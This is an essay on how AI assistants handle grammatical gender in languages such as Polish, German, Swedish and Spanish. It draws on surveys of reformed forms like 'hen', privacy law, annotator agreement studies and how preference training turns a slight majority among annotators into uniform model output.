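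A menu with only "male" and "female" leaves some people out. A participant in the Discourse thread objected to separate masculine and feminine translations for this reason, and Alhafni and colleagues acknowledge that their system excludes non-binary forms. Adding "neutral" helps, but users are still limited to the developer's options. An assistant can accept an answer in the user's own words, which a settings page usually can't. Someone who wants the Polish neuter can say so and get *zrobiłoś* for "you did", and someone who alternates between masculine and feminine can ask for that too. The assistant can use these forms on request without suggesting them to users it doesn't know.

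### Keeping the answer private

A stored form of address is personal data, even if it is labelled a grammar setting. The translation platform Transifex created separate male and female versions of Hebrew for one customer. In *Hebrew gender separation*, on the platform's forum, yaron objected that choosing between them meant asking end users for their gender, an invasion of privacy.

Some software makes a user's gender setting public. Viz Matters' *MediaWiki:Prefs-help-gender*, the help text on a university wiki, states that the setting is optional and that "This information will be public." The wiki needs the setting when it mentions one user to another. An assistant talking to one person has no such reason to publish it. According to the Hebrew speaker, Facebook lets people choose how its interface addresses them and keep the choice hidden. Google says an Android app needs a specific permission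 to read the gender set for the whole system.

European law also limits when companies may require customers to give a title. The French rail company SNCF Connect required everyone who bought a ticket online to choose *Monsieur* or *Madame*. Mousse, an association, complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021, and the case eventually reached the Court of Justice of the European Union. According to the court's summary of its judgment, *GDPR and rail transport* (2025), a customer's title is not "objectively indispensable" to a transport contract, and the company could use generic, inclusive wording, which the court called "a workable and less intrusive solution".

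The company could still try to rely on a legitimate interest in personalised messages, but it would have to tell customers about that interest when it collected their data and use only the data strictly necessary. Even then, customers' rights could outweigh that interest, especially where there is a risk of discrimination based on gender identity.

The case was about a compulsory question, so it doesn't stop an assistant from offering an optional one. But it makes a sign-up form that requires an answer hard for a developer in the EU to defend, and the court treated neutral address as a realistic alternative. Neutral address is easier in French than in polite Polish, but Polish also has workable wording, such as *proszę wpisać hasło*.

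A careful developer would store "use feminine forms" instead of "woman", let the user see and delete the note, and use it only for grammar. Storing the form protects privacy only a little, since anyone who reads the note can guess the user's gender. Limiting the note to grammar matters more, because a model that knows the user's gender may also change its advice. For people who share a device or don't want a record, the assistant can keep the answer for a single conversation.

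### Sounding cold

Native speakers' most serious complaint about neutral address is that it sounds mechanical. The Hebrew speaker in the Discourse thread said Facebook is "smooth as silk" for people who choose male or female, but shows those who choose "other" something like "What are you (male/female) thinking about (male/female)?" The speaker called this "robot speak" and compared it to writing "1 car/s" in English. Another participant thought gendered forms would make Arabic text easier to follow, and that users would feel respected if the software addressed them the way they were used to.

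These impressions come from a few people and concern short interface messages, many of them with slashes. An assistant can choose warmer wording. If a Polish user describes an exhausting day, *Odnotowano zmęczenie* ("tiredness has been noted") is neutral but sounds awful. *To musiał być męczący dzień* ("that must have been a tiring day") sounds friendly and is just as neutral, because the adjective agrees with *dzień* ("day"). Hebrew *eize yom kashe!* and Spanish *¡Qué día tan duro!* (both "what a hard day!") are neutral too. Impersonal verbs and strings of nouns cause most of the coldness, and the assistant can avoid them without marking gender.

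Still, people eventually notice the effort to avoid gendered forms. A friend who never used a gendered verb in a month of Polish conversation would seem to be hiding something. But by then most users will have used gendered forms for themselves, and the assistant should have noticed. If a user hasn't, the assistant can ask. The complaint therefore applies mainly to assistants that stay neutral after the user has made their preference clear, rather than to those that are neutral only until then.

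### Correcting a mistake

Even a cautious assistant will sometimes get the gender wrong. Suppose it writes *jeśli jesteś gotowy, zaczynamy* ("if you're ready, we'll start"), using the masculine form of "ready", and the user replies with the feminine *gotowa*. The best response is *Jasne, jeśli jesteś gotowa, zaczynamy* ("Sure, if you're ready, we'll start"), which shows that the assistant understood and lets the conversation continue.

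When a user corrects the assistant's choice of gender, a paragraph about respecting everyone's identity would make things worse. The user wanted a different grammatical ending and now has to read about the mistake, and perhaps reassure the assistant that it's fine. If an apology seems right, one word is enough. In Polish, *przepraszam* ("I'm sorry") also avoids giving the assistant a gender, unlike the masculine *pomyliłem się* or the feminine *pomyliłam się* ("I made a mistake").

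Users often don't correct the assistant explicitly. A woman it has addressed with *byłeś* ("you were", masculine) may write *byłam* in her next message. The assistant should then switch to *byłaś* without comment. If it can't tell whether the new form describes the user or someone else, it can go back to neutral wording until that is clear.

The assistant also has to correct any text it has already written for the user. If a job application says *pracowałem* throughout, fixing only the next reply leaves the applicant with a letter in the wrong gender. A short note, such as *Poprawione w całym liście* ("Corrected throughout the letter"), is useful because the user needs to know which version to send.

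Finally, the software should replace any stored note that caused the mistake. It should also repeat the new preference to the model before each reply, as it should after a change to the assistant's own gender. A user will probably forgive one wrong ending, but is much less likely to forgive the same one ten minutes after correcting it.

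## Which reformed forms speakers come to accept

An assistant can call a Spanish-speaking user *liste*, a reformed version of *listo* or *lista* ("ready"), if the user asks for it. Using reformed forms unprompted is riskier, because most readers have not chosen them and some will see a spelling mistake or a political statement. Campaigners, publishers and public bodies have tried such forms in several languages, with very different results.

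### How Swedish gained *hen*

Swedish has long had *han* for "he" and *hon* for "she". In 1966 Rolf Dunås suggested a third pronoun, *hen*, in a newspaper column, modelled on the Finnish *hän*. The linguist Hans Karlgren took it up again in 1994 (Lindqvist, Sendén Gustafsson and Bäck 2016), but it did not catch on. In a 2005 handbook, Sweden's official language advisers called the prospects of any newly invented pronoun "minimal" and recommended *den* ("it") instead. Lind Palicki, in *Från ett könsneutralt till ett inkluderande språk*, a history of this advice, writes that probably nobody then understood what change was coming.

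LGBT communities began using *hen* around 2010. In 2012 a children's book used it for the main character, and the author, the publisher and a linguist argued for the word in a large newspaper. In a review of the research, *The implementation of neo- and nonbinary pronouns*, Renström (2025) calls this a coordinated launch whose focus on children guaranteed a public debate. Opponents said the word would confuse children about their gender, and some feminists objected that it hid women. One large newspaper barred it from news reports after a columnist used it, and the Language Council of Sweden advised against it. A year later the Council accepted it but warned that it might distract readers. In 2015 the Swedish Academy added *hen* to its dictionary as one of 13,000 new words, according to the news site Rappler.

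Gustafsson Sendén, Bäck and Lindqvist (2015), in *Introducing a gender-neutral pronoun in a natural gender language*, asked people about *hen* in each of these years. Participants answered on seven-point scales, and the table shows the share who chose one of the two points at either end.

| Year | People asked | Very negative | Very positive | Never or hardly ever use it | Use it very often or always |
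|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 184 | 56.5% | 17.4% | not asked | not asked |
| 2013 | 271 | 26.1% | 40.4% | 50% | 13% |
| 2014 | 40 | 17.5% | 32.5% | 58% | 10% |
| 2015 | 190 | 9.6% | 68.9% | 25% | 10% |

The researchers recruited different kinds of people each time, which may explain part of the dramatic change in attitudes. They recruited travellers at Stockholm's central station in 2012, mostly students in 2013, and volunteers from internet forums in 2015, who were probably more interested in the subject than most Swedes. After the researchers allowed for age, politics, sexism and interest in gender issues, the year still predicted attitudes but no longer predicted how much people used the word. Many Swedes had evidently stopped minding *hen* without starting to use it often.

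Later surveys used representative samples. *Pronouns Beyond the Binary* (Gustafsson Sendén, Renström and Lindqvist, 2021) compared 1,212 people in 2015 with 2,009 in 2018. Attitudes toward *hen* had improved, most of all among the young, and about half the population used it in 2018, 14 percentage points more than in 2015. According to Renström, a third survey in 2021 found a smaller improvement, mainly among middle-aged and older people. This suggests acceptance wasn't spreading only because a new generation had grown up with the word.

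*Hen* is still much rarer than the older pronouns. The language-learning company Babbel reports one *hen* for every 13,000 uses of *han* or *hon* in 2011, one for every 416 in 2012 and one for every 133 in 2018. (The Local, an English-language news site, dates the first two figures to 2012 and 2013.) In 2023 the language advisers published a new handbook that uses *hen* in the heading of its chapter on gender-neutral writing. They describe the word as well established, but warn that some readers still take it as a signal of the writer's views.

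*Hen* has two meanings, and people don't treat them alike. It can refer to anyone whose gender is unknown or irrelevant, or to a particular person who is neither a man nor a woman. *Attitudes to gender-inclusive pronouns*, a set of conference slides by Renström, describes a study in which participants filled in the blanks in sentences. For "When a pilot is sick, ___ should stay at home", *hen* was the most popular choice. For "Lex was tired, ___ took a nap", most people preferred "he" or "she". The large surveys did not ask which meaning people had in mind, so their results can't show how many Swedes accept the second. Other evidence is mixed. *The multiple meanings of the gender-inclusive pronoun hen* (Renström, Lindqvist and Sendén, 2022) reports three studies. One, with 2,145 people, found a slight preference for *hen* as a word for non-binary people, while another, with 297, found the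 general use more popular.

Opponents had also argued that *hen* would be hard to read. Vergoossen, Pärnamets and colleagues tested this in *Are New Gender-Neutral Pronouns Difficult to Process in Reading?* (2020) by tracking the eye movements of 120 students as they read 48 pairs of sentences. The first sentence mentioned someone such as a nurse or a colleague, and the second began with *han*, *hon* or *hen*. Readers spent no longer on *hen* itself, but took 43 milliseconds longer over the next three words. That delay was 0.86 per cent of the roughly five seconds it took to read an average pair. Comprehension didn't suffer. Two thirds of the students said they rarely or never came across *hen* in daily life, so the result does not depend on constant practice, although all of them knew the word and most liked it.

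### One pronoun or a whole set of endings

*Hen* fits easily into Swedish grammar, although linguists had good reasons to expect it to fail. Pronouns, unlike nouns and verbs, belong to a small set that speakers use automatically and that rarely gains new members. But Swedes who have learned *hen* have little else to learn. Swedish verbs don't change with the subject's gender, and *trött* in *hen är trött* ("hen is tired") stays the same after *han* or *hon*. The main exception is an adjective before a noun, where *den nye läraren* ("the new teacher") suggests a man, but speakers can use the existing form *den nya läraren* for anyone. *Hen* also looks and sounds like *han* and *hon*.

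In Spanish, "the new pupil is tired" is *el alumno nuevo está cansado* in the masculine and *la alumna nueva está cansada* in the feminine. A speaker who uses the reformed ending *-e* has to say *le alumne nueve está cansade*, which changes four of the five words, and *nueve* is also the Spanish word for "nine". In Polish, a reformed "I" or "you" needs new endings for past-tense verbs and for adjectives, and the adjective endings also vary by grammatical case. A speaker who forgets one of these endings mid-sentence falls back into the masculine or feminine.

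German can be used to test directly whether the number of changes matters. The asterisk in Lehrer\*innen ("teachers") adds one sign to a plural noun, but the singular also needs a reformed article, as in der\*die Lehrer\*in. Friedrich and colleagues tested both in *The Influence of the Gender Asterisk ("Gendersternchen") on Comprehensibility and Interest* (2021). Readers found a text with asterisks mostly in plural nouns as easy to understand as the masculine version. In a second experiment, with many singular forms, readers rated the asterisk version harder to understand and less interesting.

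This limits what a developer can learn from *hen*, which doesn't help with "I" or "you". Changing how an assistant refers to itself or addresses users in Polish, Spanish or Hebrew would need the more difficult kind of reform.

### The German signs

Writers of German put an asterisk, a colon or an underscore inside a noun to include people of every gender, as in Lehrer\*innen, Lehrer:innen and Lehrer\_innen. Speakers who use these forms usually pause briefly before *-innen*. Universities and some public bodies adopted them, but public opinion became less favourable, the opposite of what happened with *hen*. In a May 2021 poll by Infratest dimap for the newspaper *Welt am Sonntag*, 65 per cent of respondents rejected gender-inclusive language, up from 56 per cent a year earlier.

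The reason can't be only that people fail to understand it. In *What affects people's use of and attitudes toward gender-inclusive language?*, a review of 34 studies, Lange and von Stockhausen (2025) conclude from earlier research that inclusive wording generally doesn't hinder readers, whatever their education. Some studies did find worse comprehension in particular conditions. In one study they cite, only 6.3 per cent of participants called such language disruptive to communication. About 40 per cent of the statements people gave stressed traditional usage, including the belief that language is too hard to change. Inclusive wording in these studies also covers ordinary nouns such as *Lehrkräfte* ("teaching staff"), so the general finding is less informative about the asterisk than the experiments by Friedrich and colleagues are.

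In July 2023 the Council for German Orthography (Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung) declined to recommend including the signs in the official spelling rules, which it maintains for the German-speaking countries. Lobin (2023), a member of the Council, complained in *Was der Rechtschreibrat beschlossen hat* that newspapers variously reported this as a failure, a continued ban and partial recognition, and explained that the Council had unanimously classed the signs as special characters. The Council confirmed and explained its position in December. Its *Geschlechtergerechte Schreibung* (2023) says that everyone deserves gender-fair language, but that spelling rules can't bring this about. It says gender-fair texts should be accurate, readable and legally clear, and should not make written German harder to learn. They should also work when read aloud, including for blind people, and when translated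 by software.

The Council's objections are especially relevant to an assistant, which may have to speak its replies or translate them. In its press release on the 2024 rulebook, the Council places the signs outside the "core" of German spelling, but acknowledges that it cannot overlook their use and promises to keep watching (Rat für deutsche Rechtschreibung, 2024). The official rules apply to schools and public administration, not to private writers or companies. Their meaning is disputed even there. Specialists in German at the Universität Gießen argued that nothing in the rules justifies marking the signs as errors in schoolwork.

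Some governments went further than the Council. Bavaria banned the signs in its authorities, schools and universities from April 2024. Hesse told its state administration not to use the asterisk, colon, underscore or internal capital (as in *LehrerInnen*), according to the teachers' union GEW Hessen (2024). Cottbus city councillors narrowly voted for a ban that covers voluntary work, and Lausitzer Rundschau's *Gender-Verbot in Cottbus* reports doubts that it is legal.

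Employers have also tried to require inclusive wording. Germany's federal maritime agency dismissed a chemist who refused to rewrite a radiation safety document in gender-inclusive language. Two Hamburg labour courts sided with her, the first in July 2025, according to *Gendersternchen müssen nicht sein* (2026), an article in the far-right magazine ZUERST!. The rulings settle her dismissal but don't make the gender asterisk unlawful.

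A developer therefore can't apply one rule to all German text. An asterisk in a letter drafted for a Bavarian official would break that office's rules, while a student's university may prefer one. Both would accept a neutral noun such as *Lehrkräfte* ("teachers").

### French, Spanish and Hebrew

French writers can combine the masculine and feminine forms of a word with a raised dot, as in *étudiant·e·s* ("students"). In 2017 the Académie française, the state-backed authority on the language, called inclusive writing a "mortal danger" to French. The prime minister told ministries that year not to use it in official texts. In 2021 the education minister barred the dot from schools, and in 2023 the Senate voted for a much broader ban.

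But the same institutions accepted other changes. Under the 2017 instruction, ministries were to use feminine titles for women and to write *le candidat ou la candidate* ("the male or female candidate") in job advertisements. In 2019 the Académie dropped its long resistance to feminine job titles. They objected to the dot and similar shortcuts, which a reader can't pronounce as written.

Readers can get used to some written forms quickly. In a French-language experiment by Gygax and Gesto (2007), people slowed down when they first saw a job title in a feminised form, but soon read later ones at normal speed. Getting used to a form within one text helps someone reading a long article more than someone who asks an assistant a single question and reads a three-line answer.

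The French counterpart to *hen* is *iel*, a blend of *il* ("he") and *elle* ("she") that the dictionary Le Robert added to its online edition in 2021. The pronoun leaves most of the problem unsolved, because adjectives and participles still have to agree with it. A writer must choose between *content*, *contente* and something like *content·e* for "happy".

The Spanish *-e* is easier to say than earlier written forms such as *tod@s* and *todxs* ("everyone"), and it resembles existing adjectives such as *responsable*, which end in *-e* whatever the person's gender. But the Royal Spanish Academy, which defends the generic masculine, regards the ending as foreign to Spanish grammar and unnecessary. The city of Buenos Aires barred teachers from using it in 2022, Argentina's national government banned it within its own administration in 2024, and El Salvador banned such forms from public schools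 in 2025. A Spanish-speaking teacher could therefore get into trouble if an assistant used *alumnes* ("students") unprompted and the teacher copied it into a letter to parents.

Hebrew speakers have had more success with forms that were already in the grammar. Double forms, which anyone can follow without learning anything new, have spread through public speech in stages. Philologos notes that during the first coronavirus lockdown, President Reuven Rivlin still greeted Israel's citizens in the masculine, but then called them *yakiray v'yakirotay*, "my dear people" in the masculine and the feminine. His successor, Herzog, doubled the word for "citizens" too.

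The designer Michal Shomer instead drew new letters so that one written word can stand for both the masculine and the feminine. *Multi-Gender Hebrew* describes 11 letters and one vowel sign, most of them built from parts of existing letters. Shomer released a free version with a digital keyboard in February 2021. A parliamentary committee, the Technion (a technical university) and several local authorities have put up "welcome" signs in these letters.

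The letters are best suited to signs, which are designed once with the right font and whose meaning visitors can guess. An assistant's reply may show empty boxes in their place if the user's device lacks the font. Shomer presents the letters as an addition to written Hebrew, so a voice assistant would still need a way to pronounce words that contain them. Both problems rule out using the letters by default, although an assistant could help someone who has installed them.

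### Feminine job titles in Polish

Polish already had the letters and endings to name a woman's profession. Speakers regularly form feminine titles with suffixes such as *-ka*, which turns *socjolog* ("sociologist") into *socjolożka*, or by changing the noun's declension, as in *minister* and *ministra*. As women entered new occupations in the nineteenth century, many such words came into use. Wróblewska, Lewandowska and colleagues explain in *Koncepcja form równościowych z asteryskiem inkluzywnym* that masculine titles became the preferred choice for women in high-status jobs during the communist period. The current use of feminine titles is therefore partly a revival, even though some of the words sound new to people who grew up without them.

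At first, the revival of feminine job titles could hurt the women it was meant to help. In *Side effects of gender-fair language* (2013), Formanowicz and colleagues found that Polish participants rated a female job applicant less favourably when her application used a feminine job title than when it used a masculine one. Conservatives were more inclined to mark her down. Readers who dislike the feminine title may take it as a sign that the applicant is a feminist, or may find it less serious.

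Later research by some of the same people suggests that familiarity matters. *Capturing socially motivated linguistic change* (2015) found that gender-fair wording could weaken support for a gender-equality proposal in Poland, where such wording was fairly new, but not in Austria, where it was well established. Masculine titles also have disadvantages. In a study that Lange and von Stockhausen cite, women considered themselves less suitable than men did for a senior post advertised only in the masculine, but the difference disappeared when the advertisement gave both forms. That study concerns how applicants respond to an advertisement, which is a separate question from how employers respond to an application.

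In 2019 the Polish Language Council, an advisory body, accepted that Polish grammar allows feminine titles and left the choice to speakers. Wróblewska and colleagues note that Poland has no official national guidance on gender-sensitive language. They argue that writers should respect each person's preference about her own title, even if they would choose a different one. An assistant helping a woman with her CV should keep whichever title she uses, whether the feminine *socjolożka* or the masculine *socjolog*. Given the 2013 experiments, silently changing it could affect her chances of getting the job.

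The same researchers propose a new written form for cases where gender is unknown. In urzędni\*k/czka ("official"), they put an asterisk after the part that all versions share and then list the endings. Writers can add a third, non-binary ending, but the researchers don't prescribe one because Polish has no agreed form. They don't want to press their proposal on anyone. They say writers often misapply the existing brackets, slashes and underscores, sometimes mixing them within one text. The new notation is more systematic, and software can convert it to other formats, but readers would have to learn it first.

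### What predicts acceptance

Reformed forms have the best chance of acceptance when they follow standard grammar. Polish *socjolożka* and French *candidate* follow patterns that speakers already know, and institutions that reject new signs have accepted words like these. A standard form can still provoke a backlash, as the Polish job applicants found, but people can understand the word even while they object to it. They may not understand a new form. According to Renström, only about a quarter of American English speakers in 2022 knew that *ze* was a non-binary pronoun, and some readers in another study took it for a misprint of "he".

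Speakers also accept a form more readily when it is easy to say. *Hen* is one short syllable, whereas the French dot and the Hebrew letters were designed for writing. The Spanish *-e* shows that ease of pronunciation isn't enough, because it is easy to say in any one word, but speakers have to repeat it throughout the sentence.

It is harder to tell whether institutional backing causes acceptance or follows it. The Swedish Academy added *hen* three years after the public debate began, when newspapers were already using it. According to Lind Palicki, the debate then seemed to level off. A dictionary editor quoted by Rappler called the entry "obviously a strength" for people who used the word. In Germany, universities backed the asterisk while some state governments banned it, so official support became part of the dispute.

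People seem to accept a form more over time if they keep meeting it in ordinary use. In the first half of 2012, Swedish newspapers mostly mentioned *hen* in articles about the word itself. In the second half they began using it in articles about other things, and Gustafsson Sendén and colleagues suspect this did more to get the word accepted than the arguments of feminists and linguists. The German polls show that a form can also become less popular as people hear more about it. Hearing more may only harden people's opinions if most of what they hear is a political quarrel.

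Acceptance also depends on the audience. Lange and von Stockhausen found that sexist beliefs consistently predicted negative attitudes, while age and gender on their own were unreliable predictors. Sweden partly departs from this pattern. In *A Sexist Language?*, Remsö, Bäck and Renström (2025) analysed surveys from 2015, 2018 and 2021 (4,987 participants in all) and found that in all three, men were more negative about *hen* and used it less than women. Men also scored higher on sexism, which was associated with resistance to the word. A developer can't infer from these findings how a particular user will react, and shouldn't guess from the user's gender.

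### Whether an assistant should follow usage or lead it

The first argument for following usage is the size of the assistant's audience. A novelist who uses a new ending affects people who chose the book, but an assistant used by millions would put that ending into homework, business letters and medical advice, for many people who don't want it and some whose employers forbid it. The company that makes the assistant would also be taking sides in a dispute that speakers of the language haven't settled. If its developers work mainly in English, they may not notice that a form such as the German asterisk signals the writer's politics.

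Those who want assistants to lead usage can reply that following it also has effects. Models already use the generic masculine in much of what they write, which gives readers more practice with it. Gustafsson Sendén and colleagues cite research in which reading gender-fair texts made people use more gender-fair language. An assistant could help a useful form spread in the same way, much as newspapers did with *hen*. Most people in the first Swedish survey, in 2012, strongly disliked the word, and it might have stayed rare if every large publisher had waited for a majority to accept it. People who are neither men nor women also have to wait longest for forms that suit them under a rule that follows the majority.

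The Swedish history supports some of each argument. *Hen* did need early users, but they were speakers who wanted it for themselves, and then writers who signed their names and answered their critics. The official advisers came later and changed their minds in public. An assistant's developer has neither the speakers' personal stake nor the advisers' public mandate. In 2005 the advisers wrongly predicted that *hen* would not catch on, though they knew Swedish far better than a technology company is likely to know the 20 or 30 languages its assistant writes. A company therefore has little reason to trust its own forecast of which ending speakers will accept.

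When an assistant refers to itself or addresses a user, the safer default is to follow established usage and switch to reformed forms on request. It should also keep reformed forms when editing a user's text that contains them, and use them for a third person whom the user describes that way. None of this imposes a new form on anyone. In Swedish, *hen* for an unknown person is now common enough to use unprompted in many texts, though a formal letter to a conservative audience might still need different wording.

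A developer can lead changes in usage more safely by staying within standard grammar. If an assistant writes *Lehrkräfte* where most Germans would write *Lehrer*, or *¿Empezamos?* where most Spanish speakers would ask *¿Estás listo?*, people see neutral wording more often without having to learn anything new. Each sentence is ordinary German or Spanish, though critics may still object if they notice a pattern.

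Any list of accepted forms also needs a date and someone who will revise it. A Swedish rule written in 2012 on the Language Council's advice would have banned *hen* and been out of date within a year. German may change too, in either direction, since the Council for German Orthography describes gender-fair spelling as "still in flux". Native speakers should review the list for each language separately, because the acceptance of *hen* in Sweden is no evidence that Poles will accept *sprawdziłum*.

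## Why native speakers and annotators disagree

A developer who asks native speakers to review its rules will get conflicting answers, and must then decide which to follow. *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications* (Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft researchers faced this problem in 42 languages and dialects. They started from a style guide with advice on inclusive writing in each language, asked native speakers what they thought of the advice, revised it, and tested the revised rules on a language model.

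### Ratings from ten speakers of each language

Ten native speakers of each language rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed with that language's guide, considering everyone who might use the product. The average rating was 4.2, compared with 4.7 for English. The table gives some of the ratings and comments.

| Language | Rating | What speakers said |
|---|---|---|
| Welsh | 4.8 | Neutral wording is simple |
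| Spanish | 4.7 | Some changes would produce malformed sentences |
| Russian | 4.5 | Plural pronouns for one person sound very unnatural |
| Ukrainian | 4.5 | Writers increasingly prefer generic terms to masculine ones |
| Arabic | 4.2 | A sentence can be politically correct but ungrammatical, or the reverse |
| Croatian | 3.9 | The language has no natural place for the changes |
| German (Germany, Switzerland) | 3.7, 3.8 | Some want the asterisk, others call it non-standard |
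| Hebrew | 3.4 | Readers don't accept the dot or the dash, which may also interrupt reading |

Many of the objections were about grammar, but speakers of several languages also expected people to reject inclusive wording as political correctness. One Croatian compared the task to "trying to install a jet engine onto a Harley-Davidson" and predicted that even a perfect solution would make somebody else angry. Speakers of Finnish, Hungarian and Turkish doubted that they needed the advice, because their languages are already largely gender-neutral.

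Each group rated different advice, so these ratings can't show which language's speakers are more open to inclusive wording. Spanish speakers may have liked a cautious guide, while Hebrew speakers may have disliked a bolder one. With only ten people per language, one person giving a 1 instead of a 5 lowers the average by 0.4. About three quarters of the participants had linguistic training, which most users of an assistant lack.

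An average can also hide disagreement. Ten lukewarm people can average 3.5, but so can five enthusiasts who give 5 and five opponents who give 2. A developer could satisfy the lukewarm group with a small correction, but any single rule would disappoint half of the divided group. Sitaram and colleagues found both strong disagreement and a low average for German, so it was closer to the divided case.

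Their revised German rule is intended to satisfy both sides. It puts ordinary neutral nouns first, such as those ending in *-kraft* or *-personal*. Where no neutral noun exists, it ranks the asterisk above the masculine alone or a double form, but allows the asterisk only "sparingly" and only if the user has already used one. This follows the user's style, but if a word has no neutral alternative and the user has never typed an asterisk, the rule discourages every remaining form. A model would then probably fall back on the masculine, which the rule was meant to prevent.

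### The test on meeting summaries

To test the revised rules, Sitaram and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o write transcripts of 20 imaginary meetings in each language, which native speakers then corrected. In one transcript, a man, a woman and someone whose gender is unclear discuss the launch of a soap. GPT-4o summarised every transcript twice, once with the rules for that language in its prompt and once without. In 27 of the languages, three native speakers checked the summaries.

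| Average across languages | Without the rules | With the rules |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries with a gender assumption | 70% | 24% |
| Summaries with a gender mistake | 26% | 14% |
| Quality, from 0 to 2 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

Gender assumptions fell sharply, and in nearly every language. But the starting figure of 70 per cent is probably higher than it would be in ordinary use, because both versions of the prompt told the model to "name and specify the gender of all participants first". A model that has to state everyone's gender will often guess when the transcript doesn't reveal it. Some of the improvement may therefore come from rules that offset an instruction few products would give.

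The results for gender mistakes are less consistent, with the rate falling in only 54 per cent of the languages. It rose slightly in Spanish, Hungarian, Dutch and Ukrainian, and very sharply in Russian. With 20 summaries per language, each one counts for five percentage points, so the small rises may reflect only one or two summaries. The Russian rise is harder to attribute to so few summaries. Perhaps the rules led the model to use masculine nouns for women whose gender the transcript had stated, but Sitaram and colleagues don't explain the rise. Hungarian has no gendered pronouns or endings, so mistakes there probably came from explicit statements of gender, which the prompt had requested.

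All of this concerns writing about other people. A meeting summary needs the right verb ending in *Anna powiedziała* ("Anna said"), but in it the assistant doesn't refer to itself as "I" and rarely addresses the user as "you". The test is good evidence that rules written for each language can change a model's output, and that developers should check each language separately. It isn't direct evidence of whether a Polish user would accept *sprawdziłem* ("I checked", masculine) from an assistant, or whether a Spanish user minds *¿Estás listo?* ("are you ready?", masculine).

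### Agreeing about gender but not about wording

The native speakers who checked the summaries agreed well on whether a text assumed a gender, with a kappa (a measure of agreement beyond chance) of 0.82. They agreed less on quality (0.63). Yet speakers of some of the same languages had disagreed sharply over the style guide.

To find a gender assumption, a rater looks for a gendered form in the summary and checks whether the transcript supports it, so two raters who disagree can usually resolve it by rereading the text. Rating a style guide is different because a speaker has to decide how people ought to write, which can't be looked up in a transcript. Five Polish annotators could all agree that *jesteś gotowy* ("you are ready") marks the user as male and still disagree about whether an assistant should write it to a stranger.

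A Polish project found the same contrast. *Integrating gender inclusivity into large language models via instruction tuning* describes the Inclusive Polish Instruction Set (IPIS), for which linguists rewrote masculine texts in inclusive Polish. Two annotators worked on each text independently, and a third reviewed their versions. When one annotator changed a text, the other also changed it about 94 per cent of the time. For individual words, the figure was 87 to 90 per cent. The team did not calculate a standard agreement score for the new wording because two annotators could correctly rewrite the same phrase in different ways. One could write *pacjenci i pacjentki* ("male and female patients"), and another could shorten the pair with an asterisk.

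More training and clearer definitions can help annotators find gendered words. They help less when annotators disagree about wording, because they have usually understood the question and prefer different answers. A developer therefore needs to know which kind of disagreement caused a low agreement score before trying to raise it.

### When a model does the judging

Human ratings are expensive, so developers often have one language model judge another model's output. Sitaram and colleagues tried this with GPT-4o and compared its judgments with the majority view of the human raters.

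| Question | Kappa between the model and people |
|---|---|
| Does the summary assume a gender? | 0.42 |
| Does it get a stated gender wrong? | 0.14 |
| How good is it? | 0.03 |

The judge was moderately reliable on gender assumptions and little better than chance on the other questions. Most summaries scored near the top for quality, which can lower kappa, but human raters still reached a kappa of 0.63 on quality. When the judge chose the better of two summaries, its choice also depended on their order. With an earlier version of the prompt, it counted assumptions as mistakes, so the researchers had to repeat the definition.

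The errors would matter in automated training, where a model learns to write whatever the judge scores highly, whether or not people agree. In Spanish, Hungarian, Russian and Ukrainian, the human raters found more gender mistakes with the rules than without them, while GPT-4o found fewer. Training on GPT-4o's scores would therefore have rewarded the model for writing worse Russian summaries.

GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may judge better. In the IPIS project, Qwen3-30B, a 2025 model, scored 114 translations into Polish for inclusive language. Its scores correlated at 0.52 with a human evaluator's and were lower on average. Developers should measure this agreement in each language before using a model's scores for training.

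A developer may not need a judge model to check that an assistant keeps to one fixed gender. An ordinary program can search the assistant's replies for endings of the wrong gender, ignoring quotations and text drafted for the user. But a program that simple can't be used to check whether a neutral sentence sounds cold.

### How a vote becomes a habit

When annotators prefer different wording, developers usually combine their answers by majority vote. Suppose three of five Polish annotators prefer the masculine *sprawdziłem* from an assistant and two prefer a neutral rewording. If all five compare 1,000 pairs of replies that differ only in this respect, the masculine wins the majority vote on every pair. The training data then look unanimous, with no record that two annotators disagreed each time.

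Voting isn't the only cause. Many developers train models by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of replies, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. Let *p* be the share of pairs in which the masculine is chosen, and let *β* be a setting that controls how closely the model stays to its earlier behaviour. If training runs to its theoretical end point, the odds that the model writes the masculine become

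new odds = old odds × (*p* / (1 − *p*))^(1/*β*)

A common value of *β* is 0.1. If the model starts out using both wordings equally often, the old odds are 1. With *p* = 0.6, the new odds are 1.5 to the power of 10, or about 58 to 1, so the model writes the masculine 98 per cent of the time, even though the data included every minority vote.

| Who labels each pair | Pairs the masculine wins | Replies in the masculine after training |
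|---|---|---|
| One annotator, chosen at random | 60% | 98% |
| Majority of three, chosen at random | 65% | 99.8% |
| Majority of five, chosen at random | 68% | over 99.9% |
| The same five every time, split 3–2 | 100% | 100% |

Real training stops before this end point, so the actual figures would be less extreme, but they would move in the same direction.

Uniformity has some value when the assistant refers to itself, since an assistant that changed gender in two replies out of five would be worse. But nobody decided on the masculine, and a slightly different group of annotators could have produced an equally uniform neutral assistant. Uniformity does more harm in addressing users, because the assistant would keep using a form that a large minority of them dislike for themselves.

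A vote also doesn't measure how strongly people feel. Six of ten annotators might prefer the masculine but be happy with neutral wording, while the other four find the masculine unacceptable. The masculine would then win six to four, although all ten would have accepted the neutral version. Asking annotators whether each reply is acceptable, as well as which is better, would reveal this.

### What Polish annotators were told

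PLLuM, a family of Polish language models built by six research institutions with government funding, shows what guidance real annotators receive. *PLLuM-Align* (Seweryn, Kołos et al., 2025) describes how 70 people wrote prompts and judged the models' replies. In one task, annotators ranked four replies to the same prompt. The best became the "chosen" reply and the worst the "rejected" one. The project trained some of its models with direct preference optimization (DPO).

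The published summary of the annotators' guidelines has no rule on the model's own gender. Annotators had to rank replies by truthfulness and helpfulness first, then by linguistic correctness, safety, fairness, coherence and conciseness. None of these criteria favors *sprawdziłem* ("I checked", masculine) over *sprawdziłam* (feminine), because both are correct Polish and equally helpful. If two replies differed only in that ending, annotators would have to choose by taste.

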